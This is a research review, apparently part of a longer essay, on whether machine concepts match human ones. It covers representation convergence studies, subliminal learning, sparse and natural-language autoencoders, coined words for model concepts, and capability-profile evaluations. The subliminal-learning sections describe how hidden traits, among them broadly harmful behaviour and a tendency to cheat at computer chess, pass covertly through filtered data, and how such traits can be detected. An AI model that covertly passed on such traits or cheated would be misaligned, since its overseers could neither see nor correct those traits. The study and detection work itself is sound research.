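In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained.

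After this correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA, a score that compares the overall layout of two representations, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things they represent as close together, but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the shared neighbours with far more pictures. In a collection of 1,024, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be almost any other vehicles. With millions to choose from, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. For one pair of models, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language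 models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Longer captions improved agreement, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strictness. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of 1,024 pictures, but only the nearest 0.00007 percent of 15 million. Agreement therefore falls at least partly because the test on the larger collection depends on finer differences. It stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, as Koepke and colleagues had themselves found.

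This explains the fall, but it doesn't make the disagreement less real. Models of the same kind still agreed fairly well under the same strict test, so vision and language models probably organise fine details differently. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for the best pair of layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. They consider it an open question whether overall layouts are converging.

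*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It reports that untrained language models resemble one another more than trained ones do (0.864 against 0.612 on CKA), so some of the similarity comes from their shared design. Among trained models, the similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Size can inflate CKA, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but they show that a high score need not come from learning about the world.

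*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compared an image classifier with human categories by adding up the classifier's probabilities at each level of a human hierarchy. If the probability is split between "rose" and "tulip", the uncertainty disappears at the level of "flower". But for most of the classifier's mistakes, moving up the hierarchy did not remove the uncertainty. The classifier seemed to group images by visual features such as colour, while the human hierarchy used biology and purpose. The paper tested one classifier against one official set of categories, so a more capable model might do better.

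None of these tests used a system much like the SmartVault's predictor, which has to model the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that do this.

### Why average similarity can miss a rare concept

A similarity score averages over many inputs, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose two models agree perfectly except on pictures of a tampered vault, which make up one picture in a million. Total disagreement about those pictures would lower the shared-neighbour score by only a few millionths. A random test set of 1,024 pictures would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including one.

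Scores for overall layout, such as CKA, have a related weakness. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions in the models' activity accounted for 80 percent of the weight in CKA. A concept that appears only in the remaining directions could be missing from one model without changing the score much.

The version of the natural-latents theorem that allows small errors has the same limitation, because it measures error by average uncertainty. If a faked video hides a theft on one night in a million, seeing the video leaves, on average, only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. By this measure the video almost completely determines whether the diamond is there, so a second agent could use the video itself as its concept of "the diamond is in the room". That agent would be wrong whenever the video hid a theft, which is when the answer matters most.

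A low score doesn't show that a concept is missing either, because two models may both represent tampering but differ in which other pictures they place closest to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the broader objection that without a way to determine what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared concept.

Most of these studies also compare machines with machines. If every strong chess program developed the same unnamed concept, of the kind researchers have looked for in AlphaZero, the programs would be highly similar and people would still have no word for it. To tell whether a particular concept is missing, researchers need cases in which that concept makes a difference. For the diamond, they would need faked videos and independent knowledge of where the diamond was.

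## Language-model behavior that existing words miss

Two sets of training data can look alike to every reader and still change a language model in different ways. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, such as "You love owls."
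2. They had the teacher continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. They trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on those examples.

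*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student model then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed from teacher to student through computer code and worked mathematics. Teachers that were broadly harmful passed on their behavior through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

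### What the filters missed

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with other models and traits. One student, a version of the model Qwen, named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 percent of replies, compared with 0.06 percent for a student whose teacher had no system prompt. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name that animal.

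They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable, which is true of single sequences but may not be true of many sequences taken together. If the 53 percent is more than noise, averaging the classifier's scores over 1,000 sequences would identify the panda data about 99 percent of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed scores.

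Other evidence suggests that simple statistics can carry a trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training data with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This data still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in small models called Pythia, and 5 to 36 percent in another family, OLMo. A reader who counted the numbers might therefore have noticed odd frequencies, but would have had no reason to connect them with an animal.

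Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase ordinary sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A language model rejected any paraphrase that changed the original meaning, and a second model rejected only about 2 percent of the rest. Students of a teacher with a preference for dolphins still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18 points. The effect was smaller for eagles (11 and 13 points) and not statistically significant for owls.

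The filters do not always fail so completely. In a related method called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions and a filter is meant to remove any hint of its preference. A later paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), reports that people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining text.

### The missing term relates data to a model

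Descriptions of training data usually cover what the data is about. By that standard, the owl teacher's numbers and a neutral teacher's numbers are both "lists of numbers with no mention of animals", but they produce different students. This is aliasing, because two different datasets get the same description. A complete record of the lists would preserve the difference between them, which is lost when someone summarises them by meaning.

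The numbers' effect depends on the model, so a better summary of the numbers would not be enough either. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) generated uniformly random numbers without a teacher model, estimated which ones would push a model towards naming elephants, and excluded some of the others from its training. This changed the model's reported favourite animal. But the numbers that worked best varied between models, even those with the same training recipe but different random starting values or data order. No single list of "elephant numbers" would work for all of them. The missing term has to describe a relation between numbers and a model, such as "these numbers push this model towards elephants".

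Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher is the starting model plus a small change Δ to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This changes the model's outputs by roughly JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes one small training step towards those outputs. If training minimises squared error, that step points in the direction JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is:

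Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, its J also differs and the argument fails.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear. It also doesn't directly cover the main experiment, where the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

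Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues did find some, though it was usually much weaker. Their table of results for number sequences compares how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it typically rose in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Typical rise in those runs, in percentage points |
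|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore a strong aid to transfer but not a strict requirement.

### Competing explanations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of subliminal learning that covers teacher models given a trait by a prompt. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues computed one for each trait by subtracting the model's average activity under a neutral prompt from its average activity under the trait prompt.

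Adding this vector to a model makes the model favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way peculiar to that model. A student that learns to imitate the number choices ends up with a similar vector and also acquires the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector didn't change the model's preference, and students didn't acquire that preference either.

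Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. To save compute, LoRA trains a small part added to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest when the added part was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing.

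Feng and colleagues showed that the first pattern came from using the same learning rate for every size. When they tuned the rate for each size, training the smallest part of the model produced the most transfer. One student trained this way named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student that trained all its weights on the same 25,800 examples. More data also strengthened the effect. Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, though it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

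Whether a preference is detected also depends on the test. Feng and colleagues found that many student models replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests, such as telling a short story. An exact-match test of the one-word answers would have recorded no preference for that animal in these models.

The steering-vector account also seems incomplete. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complicated things:

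| What the teacher had | What the student trained on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
| A habit of answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Numbers | – | 23.5% in French with a female name, 0% with a male one |
| A tendency to cheat at computer chess | Numbers | Cheated in 10.9% of games | 58.3% |

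In another experiment, a teacher model learned to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network with four inputs and four outputs. The student's answers explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. The best steering vector found matched the student on ordinary inputs, but on inputs outside the usual range it explained 11 percent, compared with the student's 29. The transfer required the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned the answer format but nothing about the function.

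### Finding a trait before naming it

When the meaning of the training data doesn't reveal a hidden trait, the change in the model's weights still might. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train a separate student model on each of several tasks, using data generated by the same teacher, and compare how the students' weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task. The method roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance. For example, a trait with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.1 scores 10, while a skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4.

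A person interprets the direction by greatly amplifying it and reading what the model writes. In tests with animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method always returns a direction, even if no trait exists. It could also miss a trait that affects the tasks unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider such a trait less dangerous because the student would express it less reliably. That view is too reassuring for a trait like the French habit, which a student could show rarely but predictably.

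In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student model trained on numbers to interpret the text prompts for an image generator, and the generator drew the teacher's animal more often. They could identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's own writing.

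All these traits have ordinary names once somebody finds them. It is harder to decide what to do with a machine's concept that has no name.

### The argument for coining words

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that existing words miss. They expect some mismatch between human and machine concepts even where a familiar word seems to fit. For example, researchers once found a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined.

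A good new word also has to be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a listener learns very little from a word as broad as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues consider a complete account of every calculation in a network too specific, and a record of only its inputs and outputs too general. They add that people must be able to grasp a new concept using what they already understand, as with the chess concepts that researchers tried to teach grandmasters.

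Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers create an embedding for the new word and put the word into prompts. For each prompt, they supply one response that shows the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding to make the first response more likely than the second, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

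In the first demonstration, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The original Gemma model never met these limits on the test questions, but with the new word it met them much more often.

The second demonstration tested the variety of Gemma's answers by having it repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20 percent, roughly what it would be if it guessed only those two numbers. A new word for "diverse" raised the success rate substantially.

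These results show that a new word can make a model do something it does poorly when asked in English, but not that English lacked the concept, since "between 400 and 600 words" is already exact. Only the third demonstration tried to learn a word from the machine. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a word for the ones it scored highly. Answers to requests for "extremely good" responses in this sense averaged 3.8, and answers to requests for "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "not good", Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the difference in scores is small.

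### Words with unexpected effects

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words for Gemma and asked it what they meant. They asked for synonyms and had Gemma answer a twelve-part questionnaire about each word. A stronger model condensed the questionnaire answers into a written description.

They checked each answer by putting it in the prompt where the new word had been. The scores below show how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behavior towards the training examples, which count as 100 percent:

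| Intended kind of answer | New word | Written description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The most surprising synonym Gemma gave was "lack", for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the typical response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. Asking for "a record answer" had no effect in a similar test, so the oddness of the noun can't fully explain the shorter responses.

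The word "lack" is a poor fit that is easy to overlook. A person reading it in a prompt would think of something missing, but the model responds by writing briefly.

A description can also work without explaining the concept well. The description for wrong answers specified confused enthusiasm, random strings of characters and misspellings. It scored 127 percent because such answers are certainly wrong, but a reader would not guess from it that the training examples were simply incorrect.

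### A vocabulary learned from the model

To coin a word in this way, somebody must first collect examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that supplied candidate concepts in the frustration tests, needs no such examples. It takes a model's internal activity x at one point in a text and tries to rebuild it from a few features in a large learned dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which the network tries to make as small as possible:

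‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here h lists how strongly each feature is active, with no negative values, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity, a sum of feature directions weighted by h. The first term measures the difference between x̂ and the original activity. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes the network for using many features. A larger λ increases that penalty.

This penalty determines which concepts enter the vocabulary. Suppose the activity is 5 units along one feature's direction and λ is 2. The network minimises (5 − h)² + 2h, where h is the strength it records, so it records 4 instead of 5. If the true strength is 1 or less, it records zero and the concept disappears from the description. Newer designs use a threshold or keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, which avoids some of this shrinkage but still drops weak features.

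The sparsity penalty can also distort what a feature means. Suppose one direction represents "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, represents "snake". Describing the word "snake" with both features at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activity with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to fold "begins with S" into the snake feature, and the general feature does not activate on "snake". *DECODE* (2026) describes such cases, known as feature absorption, as a concept with arbitrary exceptions. It adds that testing features one at a time fails to detect the problem, because each feature appears to have a single clear meaning.

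### How features get their names

A trained autoencoder gives its features numbers, not names. People usually leave the naming to language models. The procedure in *C²R* (2026) is typical:

1. Run about two million pieces of text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 15 samples and ask it to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give that description to a second language model and ask it to predict whether the feature will be active in 15 new samples.
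4. Score the description by how many predictions are correct.

The second step, labeling the features found in the model, reintroduces human vocabulary, because each label has to be a phrase that the describing model would produce. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) labels features in an image model by matching each one to a word from a large prepared list. Some word on the list is always the closest match, so even a concept that has no word gets a label.

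A label that predicts well is only weak evidence that training a sparse autoencoder found a concept the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built sparse autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed random. These scored 0.87 on the labelling test, compared with 0.90 for properly trained ones.

Learning a larger dictionary of features doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature responded to the change. Beyond a moderate size, larger dictionaries could do worse on this test.

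### What the features leave out

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in a model's internal activity it reconstructs. Korznikov and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data where they knew every true feature. Three of four leading designs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. A vocabulary built from features recovered this poorly would appear to cover most of what happens inside the model while lacking more than nine-tenths of its concepts.

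Unlike leakage in a concept bottleneck, the missing 29 percent lies outside the vocabulary. It could be unimportant detail or something that changes the model's decisions. One way to find out is to replace the model's original activity with the reconstruction and compare the outputs, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes. If the outputs differ, the features left out something the model uses. But the comparison doesn't show what is missing. It also covers only the inputs someone tries, so it could easily miss a concept that rarely matters.

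### Discovery and detection

Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods at finding or changing a concept that researchers have already chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts these results but argues that they test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. A researcher looking for deception can train a probe for it, but one who wants to know what distinguishes two sets of medical records doesn't yet know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder's list of features gives them somewhere to start.

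*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the first kind of task. Each agent had to search 131,072 features for the one that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. The best agent's features separated relevant from irrelevant texts almost as well as features chosen by experts (93 out of 100, against 99). But when the researchers amplified the features to make the model write about the concept, the best agent's scored 31 and the experts' 58, so a feature can reliably accompany a concept without having much effect on whether the model writes about it.

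Peng and colleagues' distinction is sensible because a feature doesn't need to be exactly right to suggest a good question, and a person can then test the suggestion on new data without relying on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly treats every feature description as a hypothesis to check against new examples and near misses. But the results on artificial data limit what a search can rule out. If a method misses most of the features that researchers planted, its failure to report an unknown concept is very weak evidence that no such concept exists.

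### English instead of a dictionary

The newest approach replaces the learned dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder in 2026. One part turns the activity of the language model under study into text, and a second part turns the text back into activity. Both parts are made by modifying that same model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the training reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original activity and the rebuilt version. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one at right angles to the original scores −2.

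These descriptions can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activity at four to eight points in the text than when it read the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

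A successful reconstruction doesn't show that the English is true, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model believes it is being tested. The activity might instead reflect an artificial-sounding prompt or the layout of a standard test. Either would produce the same results in the checks researchers have used, so those checks can't show that "believes" is the right word.

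The two parts could also use words in a private sense. If the part that reads the text treats "lack" as meaning "brief", the word can help it rebuild the activity while misleading a person. The first part begins by learning to imitate summaries of the preceding text written by another language model, Claude. This training should keep its English readable, but it steers the descriptions towards concepts that already have words.

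### Can a long enough description cover everything?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful because long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe a house every time and could not easily form the word "houseboat". Some people might object that new words are unnecessary because English can express any concept by combining existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept that English can do this, but the descriptions would still be long.

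As in chess, the objection holds for anything researchers have fully recorded. If the activity at one point in a model is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, a code using 50,000 English words can specify it exactly in about 4,200 words, but nobody would learn anything from reading them. The useful question is whether a description short enough to understand could also specify the activity exactly.

For the seven neologisms, a written description usually worked about as well as the new word. Leaving out the one for frequent use of "like", the descriptions averaged 92 percent and the new words 90. The exception also has a good English description, "use the word 'like' often", but the questionnaire didn't produce it. This is decent evidence for the objection, but the test favoured it because the researchers had created all seven concepts by giving a language model instructions in English, so a short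 description was bound to exist.

They also trained a word for "answers that a stronger model, Gemini, considers more probable", a phrase a person can understand without knowing how to write such an answer. Gemma produced such an answer 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time after seeing five examples. The researchers report no comparison with a written description for this concept, which would have been the better test of the objection.

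The random network in *Beyond Owls* is the clearest example of behavior that is hard to describe briefly. Its exact description is 420 numbers and the rules for combining them. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched what the student model had learned from unrelated text. They tried only a limited range of prompts, so a better one may exist, but a function with random weights is unlikely to have a short summary.

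Subliminal learning raises a different difficulty. "This model prefers owls" is a short sentence, and anyone can read the numbers that caused the preference. Once someone has trained the student model on those numbers and asked it about animals, English can state the connection. Before then, a reader with only the numbers would have no reason to write that the model prefers owls.

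## Evaluating AI agents with fixed lists of categories

People who evaluate AI agents have to choose their questions before they know which ones would reveal, for example, a preference for owls. They also need to ask every agent the same questions if they want to compare the agents. Several recent evaluation methods therefore start from a fixed list of abilities, habits or failures.

### Eighteen scales for rating test questions

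A model that scores 80 percent on a maths test may still fail an easy question and solve a hard one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict results question by question. They rate each test question on 18 scales, and then rate each model's ability on the same scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking and language (11) | Attention; understanding language; expressing ideas; learning and abstraction; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logic; quantities; space |
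| Knowledge (5) | Natural, applied, formal and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long it takes |

A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a written guide gives three sample questions for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. The levels therefore reflect how hard questions are for people. Counting the letters in a word would presumably get low ratings because almost anyone can do it, even though language models have often got it wrong.

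The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, or standard test sets. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. People and the model can evidently apply these scales in the same way, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scales cover everything that matters.

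The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, used them to compare what 14 existing benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions demand. Nine of the benchmarks got a validity score of zero. One civil service exam is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also demand considerable skill on most of the other scales.

### How a model gets its ability profile

Zhou and colleagues compute a profile in four steps:

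1. The model answers all the questions.
2. For each level of a scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. A question at level 3 for natural science and level 5 for logic would not count towards science, since the logic might explain a wrong answer.
3. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as the level rises.
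4. The area under the curve is the model's ability. It is roughly the level at which the model gets half the questions right.

Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62 percent of the 3,785 questions that remained on the natural science scale, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent but leave its ability score at 4.3. An ability score therefore doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, but it does depend on which questions they are, because two questions with the same rating may differ in some way the scales don't record.

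### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used the question ratings instead of the finished profiles. They trained a separate forecaster for each of 15 models, using the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model answered it correctly. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

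The supplement to the journal version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), adds tests with fewer numbers, which fill the last two rows of this table:

| What the forecaster used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, as an average of standard word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
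| The six most useful of the 19 numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The ratings predict about as well as the specially trained language model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, which is good evidence that they capture something general about difficulty. The 15 models are old (the strongest was OpenAI's o1), so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

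A profile can also make predictions directly. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues subtract the question's demand d from the model's ability a and convert the difference into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

An ability of 4.3 gives 79 percent at level 3 and 33 percent at level 5. They then combine the results for all the scales with the guessability number using an average that gives extra weight to low values. The best version scored 0.757, below the trained forecasters' 0.839 on familiar tasks.

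The fourth row of the table amounts to a test of an incomplete vocabulary. Removing 13 of the 19 numbers lowered the score on new benchmarks by only 0.005. One of the 13 was the scale for modelling other minds, an ability that matters a great deal if an agent has to negotiate or comfort someone. Few of the benchmark questions require much of that ability, so an evaluator who left out the scale would hardly notice a difference in the overall score.

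### What a missing scale would look like in the errors

Suppose that 100 questions have the same 19 ratings, and a model answers 70 correctly but fails the 30 that require spelling out a word, an ability with no scale of its own. A forecaster that uses only the ratings has to give every question the same chance of success, and the best choice is 70 percent.

The prediction error, or residual, is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the predicted chance:

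| Questions | Number | Result | Predicted chance | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spelling needed | 70 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +21 |
| Spelling needed | 30 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −21 |

The residuals add up to zero, so the forecaster is perfect by the usual check, which compares predicted and actual success rates. On familiar tasks, the trained forecasters had an average error of about 1 percentage point by this check, but that doesn't rule out a missing scale. Its effect would appear only if someone sorted the errors by a property outside the list, such as whether a question involved spelling. If a model had an unusual strength that the scales don't measure, it would instead succeed unexpectedly wherever that strength helped.

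Repeated runs would help distinguish this from chance, as with the door in the Zelda game. If the model got most questions either right every time or wrong every time, some unrecorded difference would have to separate the two groups. That difference might not be an ability, because the model could have memorised some of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues say that adding useful features could reduce some of the errors. They class other errors as irreducible, including those caused by memorised questions or small changes in wording. They point out that two phrasings of a question that lead to different answers would usually get the same ratings. This is aliasing, and the errors are irreducible only for someone limited to these scales. A person who knew which questions had been in the training data could predict some of these errors.

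The weaker results on new benchmarks have at least two possible explanations. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their questions cover too few combinations of demands. The results could also be weaker because the scales leave out a demand that affects performance. On familiar tasks, a forecaster can learn that a certain combination of ratings usually comes from, say, a chemistry benchmark where the model often fails for a reason the scales don't capture. Questions in a new benchmark may have the same ratings without that difficulty. Testing new benchmarks whose ratings closely match the old ones would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

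### Matching profiles to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to office work. It also uses 18 scales, but a different set, covering memory, self-control and planning, objects and space, and social skills. One scale measures working memory, which the earlier paper had called "not very insightful" for AI systems. Several people worked on both papers, so even closely connected researchers can choose quite different lists.

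One study profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work. The systems varied more across capabilities than across model families, and different kinds of work needed much the same core capabilities.

Prunty and colleagues chose not to use the skills listed in O\*NET, a widely used database of occupations. Those skills distinguish one worker from another, so they leave out capacities that nearly all adults share. An AI agent may lack one of these capacities, and a vocabulary that works well for comparing job applicants would have no term for the problem.

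Prunty and colleagues' scores rank systems by how well they match the capabilities a job needs most, but don't test whether a system is good enough. Suppose a job gives weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent to three capabilities, and a system has levels of 5, 5 and 1. A simple weighted average is 4.6, even if the job requires at least level 3 on the third capability. A capability missing from the list has no weight. They therefore recommend using the scores to decide which systems to try out, not as a replacement for trials.

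### A codebook of 23 habits

Agents with the same abilities can work in different ways. When a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, one agent asks which tablet it is, and another gives instructions for several. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a list of such differences by looking at what agents did.

Researchers had eight models each carry out 17 everyday tasks three times, with one task from each of 17 areas of life and work. A language model played the user. Three of the researchers and three language models then read all 408 records and proposed 716 "axes", each with a definition and a set of labels. One axis, for example, covers whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both, or not at all. A language model merged overlapping proposals, and the researchers cut the list to 23.

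They removed any axis whose differences did not recur across tasks. This makes the list more general, but each area had only one task, so a habit confined to one area could not recur. If an agent became secretive only when dealing with money, the axis that captured this would probably have been removed.

Song and colleagues tested the 23 axes on 17 new tasks against two existing lists. One was a psychologist's set of ten human values, and the other, Act-ONOMY, had 46 kinds of agent action:

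| List | Correctly tells two models apart | Agreement between different judges | Agreement of one judge with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 habits | 92.2% | 0.718 | 0.851 |
| Ten human values | 72.8% | 0.383 | 0.650 |
| 46 agent actions | 87.2% | 0.755 | 0.830 |

The judges were language models, and a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The list drawn from agents' own records scored clearly higher than the list borrowed from human psychology, but its lead over the list of agent actions was smaller.

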